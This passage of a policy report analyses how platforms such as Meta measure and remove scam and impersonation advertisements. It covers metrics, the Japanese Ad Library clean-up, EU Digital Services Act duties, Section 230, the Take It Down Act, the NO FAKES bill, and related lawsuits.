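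The 15 billion figure counts every time an advertisement is shown, while the 159 million figure counts each advertisement once. If Meta shows one advertisement to a million people, that adds a million to the first figure and one to the second. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its preliminary findings of December 2026, in which millions of deceptive advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU.

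Removing 159 million advertisements in a year works out to about 436,000 a day. If those were all the higher-risk scam advertisements on Meta's platforms, each would have needed to be shown about 34,000 times to produce 15 billion showings a day. The advertisements on the pages that Debunk.org reported reached far fewer people, about 400 each, based on the combined reach of 2.34 billion that SecurityBrief UK gives.

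This suggests that Meta never removed many higher-risk advertisements, but the comparison is loose. The 15 billion figure dates from 2024 and the removals from 2025, reach counts people rather than the number of times an ad was shown, and one group of pages may not be typical. Some campaigns were also very large, including four that Meta removed in 2025, which had together brought in $67 million of advertising revenue a month.

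Meta has publicly disputed a different internal estimate, its staff's projection that 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from scams and other banned advertising. Company spokesman Andy Stone called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected one.

In March 2026 David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, put the objection differently, saying that the estimate "contained ads that didn't actually violate our scam policies", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads amid accusations*. Those advertisements may still have been dishonest, as most of the advertisements on the Singapore police list were dishonest without violating the policies.

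The same doubts could apply to the figure of 15 billion advertisements a day. If "higher risk" meant a high score from a classifier, some of those advertisements were probably legitimate. Even if half were, Meta would still have shown 7.5 billion scam advertisements a day.

### The published figures side by side

Other companies' figures use different units. In its 2024 ads safety report, Google said it had blocked or removed 5.1 billion advertisements under all its rules. It credited the suspension of more than 700,000 advertiser accounts with a 90% fall in reports of scam advertisements that impersonated public figures. Google's 5.1 billion can't be meaningfully compared with Meta's 159 million, because Google's total includes many advertisements that broke rules unrelated to fraud.

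| Figure | Period | What it counts | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: 159 million scam advertisements removed, 92% proactively | 2025 | Separate advertisements | How many it missed, or how often people saw them |
| Meta: more than 20 million accounts removed for impersonating large creators | 2025 | Accounts posing as one group of people | Impersonation of anyone less prominent |
| Facebook: 1.1 billion fake accounts removed, 99.90% proactively | Fourth quarter of 2025 | All fake accounts, including those for pets and businesses | How many posed as a real person |
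| Facebook: about 5% of daily users fake | Fourth quarter of 2025 | An estimate of the fakes that remain | What those accounts do |
| Meta: under 0.1% of content removed wrongly | Third quarter of 2025 | Mistakes among all posts | The chance that a removal is wrong |
| Meta: precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | First half of 2026 | Correct removals under all rules | Precision for impersonation alone |
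| Google: 5.1 billion advertisements blocked or removed | 2024 | Violations of any advertising rule | How many were impersonation |
| Meta's internal estimate: 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day | 2024 | Showings | How many separate advertisements there were |

Two companies can publish measures that look the same but have different denominators. Google said in 2025 that it had verified the identity of more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta says that verified advertisers account for 70% of its revenue and that it wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. It describes the remaining 10% of revenue as coming from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. If the largest tenth of Meta's advertisers brought in 70% of its revenue, Meta could reach the 70% figure by verifying only that tenth. A share of advertisers is more informative about fraud because, by Meta's own analysis,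 new and unverified advertisers cause a disproportionate amount of the harm.

### Why fewer reports may not mean less abuse

Platforms often cite falling user reports as evidence that their measures work. Stone said in November 2025 that reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A month later, Meta said they had fallen by more than 50% in 15 months, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* (2025). The two figures probably describe the same decline. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) reports that impersonation reports about large creators fell by 33%, while Meta removed 20 million accounts posing as them.

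The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = views of scams × share of viewers who notice × share of those who report

User reports of scams would halve if views of scams halved and nothing else changed. They would also halve if views fell by 20%, the share of viewers who noticed the scam fell by 25%, and the share of those who reported it fell by about 17% (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). They would halve even if views rose by 25%, as long as the share who noticed fell by 50% and the share of those who reported fell by 20% (1.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5).

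Generative AI has made it more likely that users will miss more impersonation. They may also become less willing to report it, because some victims already expect the platform to do nothing. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta hadn't given users adequate tools for reporting scam advertisements, and people who can't find the right form aren't counted in the reporting statistics.

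In the section on AI-generated giveaway posts in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta warns that "platforms cannot rely on user reports as a single deterministic signal". If users don't report a kind of scam because they don't recognise it, the absence of reports is weak evidence that it has gone away. For the same reason, the 22% fall in reports of celebrity scams, which Meta attributed partly to face matching, is weak evidence that those scams became less common.

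Reports can also rise because impersonators become easier to find and report. The post about creators announced a test of a tool that detects possible impersonators and lets creators report them from one place. If the tool works, creators will probably file more reports even if there are no more impersonators than before. A company that counts fewer reports as success would then appear to be doing worse.

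To separate these explanations, a platform could show a random sample of users several advertisements, including known scams that it has made harmless, and ask which ones look suspicious and whether they would report them. Repeating this every few months would show whether people's noticing and reporting had changed, and the platform could correct the trend in reports for any change.

### The searches that came up clean

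Outsiders who distrust a company's own figures can search for scam advertisements themselves. Since 2018 Meta has run the Ad Library, a database where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram advertisements by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators used it to check how well Meta was dealing with a flood of investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements, some of them AI-generated.

A Reuters investigation, republished by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, describes how Meta responded when it feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. Meta's staff knew that the regulators treated the Ad Library as a "simple test" of the company's efforts. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted suspicious results from both the library and the platforms.

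By the end, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing. Japan didn't impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, though the documents don't prove that the clean-up is why.

Stone denied that this was misleading, saying Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the search results. Each deletion did protect people, but in their documents, staff described the purpose as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

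A search is a useful test only if the advertisements it finds are representative of those it misses. Suppose that Meta's platforms carry 10,000 scam advertisements in a country, and that the regulators' usual keywords find 1,000 of them. If staff delete 950 of these, the regulators see a fall of 95%, although the total has fallen by only 9.5%. Deleting 950 of the 10,000 at random would have helped users just as much, but the regulators would have seen a fall of about 9.5%.

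Meta made the tactic part of what it called a "general global playbook" for the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and other markets. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to imitate the searches regulators might make. Meta also changed the library so that searches returned only active advertisements by default, which hid the fraudulent ones it had already blocked. It reran its enforcement checks on the advertisements that new searches returned. Managers considered removing keyword search but feared how regulators would react.

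When outsiders count scams using predictable keywords, a low or falling number may mean that a platform is removing scams everywhere, or only where people look. High numbers are more trustworthy, because earlier removals can only lower the total, as with the 634,041 scam advertisements that KommAustria found by keyword search.

The clean-up may even have raised Meta's proactive rate. If Meta's staff imitate a regulator's search and delete an advertisement they find, it would presumably count under the company's definition as one that Meta found before anyone reported it.

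### What EU reporting rules add

Companies chose most of these metrics themselves, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a common set. Very large platforms must publish a transparency report twice a year, and they have had to collect the data under a shared template since July 2025. Meta moved its reports from quarterly to half-yearly in 2026 to fit these requirements.

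A platform must report how many user notices it received for each type of alleged illegality, how many came from trusted flaggers, what action it took and the median time it took to act. For content it found on its own initiative, it must break down its restrictions by type of violation and detection method. It must also report how many users complained about its decisions and how many decisions it reversed. These figures describe both approaches more fully than a proactive rate does, because they include notices that led to no removal.

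The law also requires indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation and its "possible rate of error". It doesn't specify how to measure these, and the method can greatly change the result. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. A platform that has people re-examine a random sample of the removals will find an error rate of about 10%. If it instead counts only the decisions it reversed on appeal, and 20 of the 100 wronged users appeal and ten win, it will report 1%. Making appeals harder would lower the reported rate further.

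Neither method counts the impersonations that the software did not act on. A classifier with a threshold so high that it removes almost nothing could therefore have a very low error rate under the Act.

The EU also requires platforms, except small ones, to send the Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and the Commission publishes these statements in a searchable database. Each statement records whether the case began with a notice or the platform's own investigation, and whether software detected the item or made the decision. Researchers can therefore compare how platforms say they find fraud, case by case, without relying on company summaries.

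The database holds platforms' reasons for restricting content but not the content, so nobody can use it to check whether a removed video was a deepfake. It also omits notices that platforms rejected, because those led to no restriction. The law exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons, and mass-produced scam advertisements may fall under that exemption. A platform that applied the exemption broadly would seem to have much less fraud than one that reported every case.

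The Act's rules on advertising archives would also let outsiders weight scams by the number of people they reached. A very large platform must keep a public record of each advertisement, including its reach, for a year after its last showing. If the platform removed the advertisement for breaking a rule, the record still gives its reach and the reason for removal but leaves out the content and the advertiser's name, so outsiders can't tell from it who was impersonated.

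### Figures that would allow a fair comparison

Two invented platforms show how misleading the usual headline can be. Each has 100 impersonating advertisements, and each advertisement would get 10,000 showings if nobody stopped it. On both platforms, software removes an advertisement after 1,000 showings, and a report leads to removal after 5,000:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by software | 46 | 48 |
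| Removed after reports | 4 | 32 |
| Never removed | 50 | 20 |
| Proactive rate | 92% | 60% |
| Showings that happened | 566,000 | 408,000 |
| Showings prevented | 43% | 59% |

Platform B protects people better in every way that matters to them because it also acts on user reports, but acting on those reports makes its proactive rate much lower.

The most useful single figure would be the share of ad impressions that come from impersonating ads. Unlike raw totals, it corrects for the size of the platform, and it reflects the combined effect of detection and reporting. Organic content, meaning posts and accounts that nobody pays to promote, would need a separate comparable figure, since platforms can review ads before they run but not private messages.

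To compare the two approaches, a reader would also need the precision and recall of detection for impersonation alone, the share of valid reports that led to action, and the number of views before removal under each approach. Random samples of unflagged content would give an estimate of recall. The figures would all have to use the same definition of impersonation. The platform's own policy is a poor source for that definition, because a platform with a narrow rule would appear to have little to remove.

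Someone other than the platform should draw and label the samples. Given the Japanese clean-up, the sampling method also needs to be unpredictable. Researchers could choose advertisements at random from all those shown that week, or keep their keywords secret and change them between tests. They would also have to ask the people in the advertisements whether they had consented.

Loss figures can provide an outside check on the result. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payments-related scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. In February 2024, police in Singapore said that fraudsters had reached more than 90% of social media fraud victims there through Facebook or Instagram. These numbers don't depend on any platform's policies or reporting forms, although they partly reflect how many people use each service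 and how many victims come forward. Dividing the losses by the time people spend on each platform would make the comparison fairer. Banks could also count impersonation cases separately if they asked victims who the fraudster had claimed to be.

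## Laws under which liability begins with a notice

A platform that leaves an impersonation up has to pay for the harm only if a law makes it liable. EU law treats the platform as a host, a company that stores what other people post. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, and once it knows, it avoids liability only if it acts quickly. Lawyers call this system notice and takedown because the knowledge usually comes from a notice.

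Making hosts liable only after notice is a compromise. A host can't read every post the way a newspaper editor reads every article before printing it, so if hosts were liable from the moment of upload, many would refuse content from strangers. But if they were never liable, someone who could prove that an account was impersonating them would have no claim against a host that ignored the proof.

### What the rule rewards

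Suppose someone reports a post that has a probability p of being illegal. Let L be what the host expects to pay in damages or fines if it leaves an illegal post up, and V what it loses by removing a lawful one. A host that considers only its own money should remove the post when:

p > V / (V + L)

This is the earlier threshold formula, but it counts only the host's costs instead of everyone's. An ordinary post is worth very little to a host. If that value (V) is $1 and the liability for leaving up an illegal post (L) is $1,000, the host should remove the post whenever the chance that it is illegal exceeds 0.1%. The host also has no reason to investigate, because a $5 review can save it at most the $1 the post is worth. High liability therefore gives hosts a reason to remove posts when in doubt.

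A rule under which liability begins with a notice can make a platform too quick to remove people's posts. It can also make the platform too slow to remove fraudsters' paid advertisements, because the platform keeps the fraudsters' payments and few victims sue.

A host can also reduce its liability by learning less about what it hosts. Suppose it scans its advertisements and finds 10,000 suspicious ones, but its reviewers can check only 6,000 in time. If the law treats the scan's findings as knowledge, the host risks liability for the other 4,000. If it had never scanned, it would not risk liability until somebody complained. For the same reason, it might prefer a reporting form that few people manage to complete.

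### How hosts respond in practice

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008), by the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, found that how quickly an illegal website is taken down depends mostly on who wants it gone. Phishing sites, which pose as a bank to steal passwords, typically disappeared within hours once the bank's contractors knew about them. Sites with images of child sexual abuse lasted about a month on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere and carry much heavier penalties than phishing.

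The difference came from who sent the notices. Banks paid companies to pursue hosts in any country, while hotlines for abuse images generally contacted only hosts at home and passed foreign cases to the police or to partner hotlines. Sites that recruited "money mules", people who move stolen money, also lasted much longer than phishing sites. They harmed all banks but did not impersonate any particular one, so no single bank had much reason to get them removed.

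The same pattern probably holds for impersonation on social media. Banks and celebrities can pay someone to send notices every day, which a private person can't do. A profile of an invented soldier resembles the mule sites, since it harms many people but nobody in particular has a reason to pursue it. The comparison is limited because the hosts in the 2008 study mostly earned nothing from phishing sites, whereas platforms sell advertising to fraudsters.

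Large platforms don't seem to fear losing their immunity over scam advertisements. EU law already applied when Meta refused or ignored most of the notices in the Polish and BEUC tests. A company that expected to pay for each wrong refusal would probably have checked the notices more carefully.

The evidence for excessive removal comes mostly from copyright, where complainants are organised and damages can be high. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted an out-of-copyright nineteenth-century text with ten hosting companies and then complained as a fictitious rights holder. Seven of the ten removed it. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million American removal requests, most of them automated. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the work named in the request, and about 28% more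 were of doubtful validity for other reasons. These percentages don't measure how often hosts wrongly complied, but some hosts interviewed for the study said they removed material to avoid the risk of liability.

Heavy fines don't always lead platforms to remove everything users report. From 2018 a German law required large platforms to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of that year YouTube removed or blocked about 27% of the items reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. The fines punished systematic failures rather than single mistakes, so refusing any one complaint carried little financial risk. The percentages don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

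### The Digital Services Act

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act gives hosts immunity in the EU, which they lose if they fail to act "expeditiously" after gaining actual knowledge of illegal content. The test is stricter for damages claims, where awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. The Act sets no deadline in hours. Losing the immunity doesn't by itself make a host liable, since the victim still has to show that another law, usually a national one, makes the host responsible.

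According to the Act's preamble, general awareness that a service carries illegal content is not enough to show knowledge of a particular item. Meta's internal estimate that it showed 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day would therefore not establish that it knew about any one of them. A victim normally needs a notice to prove that.

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to accept notices electronically. The form must let people explain why the item is illegal, give its exact location, supply a name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the illegal item only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A footballer's notice would probably meet that standard if he linked to a gambling endorsement and wrote that he never recorded it, but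 a notice containing only "this is fake" probably would not. The host must confirm that it received the notice, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender what it decided and whether it used automation.

Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Courts can still order a host to stop a specific infringement. The Act also requires very large platforms to reduce risks, as the next section explains.

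The worry that a host gains knowledge of illegal content by searching for it has a basis in case law. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a case about counterfeit goods, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can become aware of illegal activity through an investigation it started itself. A company that looked for fakes could therefore lose legal protection that it would have kept by not looking.

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, hosts don't lose their immunity solely because they search for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. That protection doesn't cover what they do with the results. If a reviewer confirms that an advertisement shows a cloned celebrity and leaves it up, the company knows about the advertisement and can lose its immunity, however it found out.

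It is hard to say whether a host is aware of an item that software has flagged but nobody has checked, because the Act doesn't specify how high a score has to be to count as awareness. A score of 60% probably isn't enough, but a company that charges an advertiser a penalty price for probably being a fraudster would find it harder to claim that it noticed nothing. Suspecting an advertiser is still different from knowing that a particular advertisement is illegal, so the legal risk is uncertain. This gives hosts some reason not to produce scores they can't follow up.

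The immunity also covers only neutral hosts. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court of Justice said that a marketplace could lose it by helping sellers promote their offers or improve their presentation. A platform that offers tools to write or design advertisements might lose it for the same reason. Data protection law is another limit. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), someone had posted an advertisement that made a woman appear to offer sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that hosting immunity did not release the website from its data protection duties, which included checking such sensitive advertisements before publishing them.

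### How far one notice reaches

A notice covers one item, but a fraudster can post the same video again within minutes. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove identical copies of an illegal post and equivalent posts whose message is essentially unchanged. The host has to scan everyone's posts to find them, but the court didn't consider this general monitoring because the host is looking for one specified statement. The order must be precise enough that the host doesn't have to judge the legality of each variant.

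German courts have gone further and applied this duty after an ordinary notice. Heuking's *Facebook's obligation to review content of similar meaning* (2024) describes a case about a meme that falsely quoted a member of the German parliament as telling Germans to learn Turkish. In January 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that Facebook had to look for versions with the same meaning, even if that sometimes required a person to evaluate them.

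The same court applied the principle to a deepfake on 4 March 2025, in urgent proceedings that MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* summarises. The physician and science journalist Eckart von Hirschhausen had found an AI-generated video in which he seemed to advertise a weight-loss product. Meta removed it when he complained but took down a nearly identical video only after he complained again. A lower court refused to order Meta to stop distributing all videos with the same content. The Frankfurt judges overturned that decision, according to heise's *Doctor wins in court*, and Meta cannot appeal.

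The judges listed changes that leave a video "identical in meaning", such as a different resolution, size, crop or colour filter, altered typography, or an added caption that doesn't change the message. Fingerprinting can find many of these copies automatically, but not AI-made variants with a new script, background and product. Deciding whether such a variant still has the same meaning is harder, and might require the kind of legal judgement that the Court of Justice wanted to spare hosts. To be safe, the person in the video would have to send another notice about the variant.

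Munich courts have confirmed that a complaint is enough to trigger a platform's duty to act on a fake profile. The regional court (LG München I, 2025) held that a host becomes liable if it leaves an identity misuse online for an unreasonable time after a clear notice. The higher court's ruling, *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (OLG München, 2026), reached a similar result and added that the Digital Services Act doesn't prevent it. A profile can violate a person's rights by using their name or photographs, even if they haven't lost money.

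### Section 230: immunity that survives a notice

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection applies even if the service knows about the content. The leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), involved impersonation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to America Online repeatedly, but new messages kept appearing. The appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his suit even though the company knew about the messages.

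The judges' reasoning was much like the formula above. A service that became liable after each notice would have to investigate quickly or remove whatever people complained about, and it would have a reason not to police its own site. Congress had wanted to encourage such policing. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it screened its users' messages, so the screening had exposed Prodigy to liability.

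Section 230 sets the liability L to zero, so platforms have no legal reason to remove too much content or to avoid learning about violations. It also removes their legal incentive to handle notices. If Meta mishandles an American's valid report about an impersonator, Section 230 will usually protect the company, leaving it to worry only about its reputation, advertisers and regulators.

Section 230's protection for platforms has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. Copyright therefore has its own notice-and-takedown procedure, under which users can send a counter-notice and anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be sued for damages. Americans who own footage used in a deepfake may be able to use this procedure, but a fake made from scratch usually contains nothing they own.

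### The Take It Down Act

In the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, Congress created a duty to remove intimate images that begins with a notice. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images that look authentic. It also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this part of the Act (FTC, 2026).

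The request must identify the image, help the platform find it, state in good faith that the person shown didn't consent, and include a signature and contact details. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the procedure applies broadly to websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content. Failing to comply can cost $53,088 per violation.

The Act protects people in some of the worst impersonation cases, but it covers only intimate images. Most of the fakes in this report fall outside it, including the fake Ronaldo promoting a game and the fabricated speech by a Scottish councillor. Its duty to remove copies is also narrower than the Frankfurt court's, because "known identical copies" doesn't clearly cover a slightly altered version.

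The FTC began enforcement in May 2026 by sending warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones, because the companies appeared to give victims no way to request removal. The agency also launched a complaint site. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give each request a report number and send victims updates, which would help the many people who hear nothing after reporting. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints from people whose requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours. No FTC lawsuit under the removal rule has been reported so far.

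Critics worry most about false requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned before the Act passed that people could use it to remove lawful images they disliked. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, supported the criminal provisions but also thought the removal procedure could be misused. Unlike the copyright procedure, the Act has no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false request. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

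The formula illustrates their concern. Suppose that removing a lawful image costs a platform $1 and that the FTC fines it for one in every 1,000 valid requests it ignores. Ignoring a valid request then costs about $53 on average, so the platform saves money on average by removing any image with more than about a 2% chance of being covered. A campaign like the Vietnamese network's, which reported its critics as impostors, could exploit such a system with far fewer complaints.

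No one knows yet how often this happens, because the procedure is only months old. Platforms can quickly check whether a picture is intimate, so false requests about ordinary posts should be easy to reject. False requests about intimate images that the person shown agreed to publish are harder to identify, because the file doesn't show whether they consented. A counter-notice would help in those cases, but it would also give abusers a way to delay removal. Congress could allow counter-notices after the image has been removed, so that mistakes could be reversed without making victims wait.

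### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act would extend notice and takedown to deepfakes of anyone's voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) gives its number as S. 4591. No later vote has been reported. If the full Senate and the House don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

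Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would give people an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims, so it wouldn't protect platforms from claims based on this right. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised deepfakes could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets uploaders send a counter-notice if they think a removal was wrong. An amendment limits liability when a deepfake happens to resemble somebody who isn't famous.

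YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful content and that the bill's counter-notice system is unworkable. Several senators from both parties raised concerns about free speech, but the committee advanced the bill.

The size of the penalty supports NetChoice's concern. If platforms expected to pay it in one in 1,000 cases, the expected cost of wrongly leaving up a deepfake would be $750, and keeping up a post worth $1 would make financial sense only if the chance that it was unauthorised were below about 0.13%. The counter-notice makes errors easier to correct than under the Take It Down Act, but only if uploaders are willing to use it. The good-faith standard could matter more, since a platform that reviewed notices carefully and made an honest mistake might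 owe nothing.

### Scam advertisements and who wrote them

One way American victims of scam advertisements have tried to get around Section 230 is by arguing that the platform helped write the advertisement, so the information didn't come only from a third party. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest used a version of this argument after more than 1,000 advertisements with his likeness appeared on Facebook in Australia in 2023. A judge let his case continue because the parties disputed whether Meta's advertising systems were neutral tools or contributed to the content, according to The Fiji Times' *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit*.

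Generative AI strengthens the argument. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over advertisements that appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a trading group that could supposedly earn 30 to 40 percent a day. People who responded were led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended shares in a Chinese education company. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days, then fell to 15 cents after the market learned how many shares the scammers' partners had acquired. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

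On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case. The investors alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), by the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet, describes how a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about weekly returns of 10% and it added sales pitches, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything illegal. The judge replied that the tool's wording was Meta's creation, even if the scammers had inspired it. He let claims for aiding fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment proceed.

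Meta also argued that knowing about fraud in general didn't mean it knew about these advertisements. Seeborg agreed with the principle but thought the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could find Meta knew they were fraudulent once they had passed through its review. Meta answered that software, not people, had reviewed them, and he called that response "confounding".

Tushnet objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. She has a point, because a company could read the ruling as a reason to check less, which is the problem Article 7 tries to solve in Europe. But the judge also thought Meta might have gained its knowledge earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool to combine a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous profits. A company can avoid that risk and keep its review by having the tool refuse such requests.

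The investors' victory lasted less than three months. Meta moved to dismiss again, citing a 1998 federal law that bars large class actions under state law over misrepresentations connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Under the investors' own theory, Meta had helped make false statements that led people to buy shares, so Meta argued that the law barred their case. Seeborg agreed on 11 June in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and dismissed the case without prejudice, meaning that the investors may try again. On the same day, Pape (2026), in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, reported that the fraud claims could proceed, based on the earlier ruling.

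The dismissal did not affect the March reasoning about AI tools. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, the investors are unlikely to bring a federal securities claim, which is difficult to plead. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason as Seeborg, and *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that those investors have appealed. The securities law shouldn't bar suits by people who lost money on fake medicines or loans. It may not bar a class action that three users filed in September either, since they say scammers had them send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

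People whose faces fraudsters use have done worse in court. Two Florida financial advisers, John Suddeth and Sara Perkins, sued Meta over a similar share scheme that used their likenesses, arguing that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. On the same day as his first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed their complaint under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen the content. In an amended complaint, the advisers conceded that the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp groups. Meta calls this concession "fatal" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At a hearing, the judge described Meta's arguments as "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

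The two cases give platforms an odd incentive. A company keeps its immunity if it recommends a fraudulent advertisement to millions of people but may lose it if its AI improves the advertisement's wording, even though the recommendation may do more harm to victims. The distinction follows from the text of Section 230, under which immunity depends on who provided the information rather than on how much damage the platform did.

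Public authorities are also testing the limits of liability. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026) announces the California county's suit against Meta over scam advertising. According to a notice listed by Newsroom America, the FTC asked for comments in September on whether to amend its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies to address practices that optimise advertisements.

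### Meta's promises before the Ninth Circuit

Facebook users have also sued Meta for breaking its own promises. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, which began in 2021, users who say they lost money to scam advertisements point to Facebook's terms of service, which said Meta would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred all the users' claims except those based on the contract, because a duty Meta took on by making a promise is separate from its role as a publisher (Nelson, 2024).

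In September 2025 the trial judge, Jeffrey White, ruled that the users could pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. He also found Meta's disclaimer of liability for third-party advertisements "unconscionable", according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. In *Bouck*, Seeborg instead read Meta's terms as rules for users rather than promises by Meta. White had already sent the question to the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 because there were substantial grounds for disagreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026).

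Meta argues that its statements warn users that it may remove their posts but don't oblige it to remove anything. In September it told the court that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping every misleading item from users (quoted in MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Consumer groups supporting the users reply that Meta chose the word "will" and gave concrete examples of the action it would take, such as removing content and disabling accounts (Jain and Wiley, *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta*, 2026).

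Meta's argument about impossibility addresses a broader claim than the one in the terms. A promise to act on what it learns requires Meta to respond to the scams it knows about, not to find every scam. The harder question is what counts as learning. A user's report of a specific advertisement is the clearest case, while a classifier's score raises the same doubts as under the Digital Services Act.

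No decision on the appeal has been reported. If the users win, American platforms could face something close to the European rule, based on contract instead of statute. But a company can rewrite its terms, and a ruling that enforced Meta's promises would give other platforms a reason to promise less.

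## Laws that require platforms to act before a notice

A fake advertisement that runs for one afternoon can take people's money and disappear before anyone sends a notice. Some governments therefore require platforms to act before anyone complains. A platform may have to assess and reduce the risk of impersonation on its service, use a named technology such as face matching, or verify advertisers before showing their advertisements. A few laws also make platforms share victims' losses, which lets each company choose how to prevent them.

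Regulators can enforce only what they can check, so each duty has its own loophole:

| Duty | What the regulator checks | How a platform can comply without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risk | The assessment and the measures that follow it | Describe the risk well and choose measures that cost little revenue |
| Use a named technology | Whether the technology is running | Run it on few people, or with a threshold so strict that it rarely finds anything |
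| Verify identities | Whether advertisers passed the check | Accept weak documents or front companies |
| Share losses | Claims from victims or their banks | Contest each claim, or avoid learning about the fraud |

### The Commission's case against Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, whether or not they know about any particular advertisement. Platforms can choose the method, and the Act's ban on general monitoring still applies.

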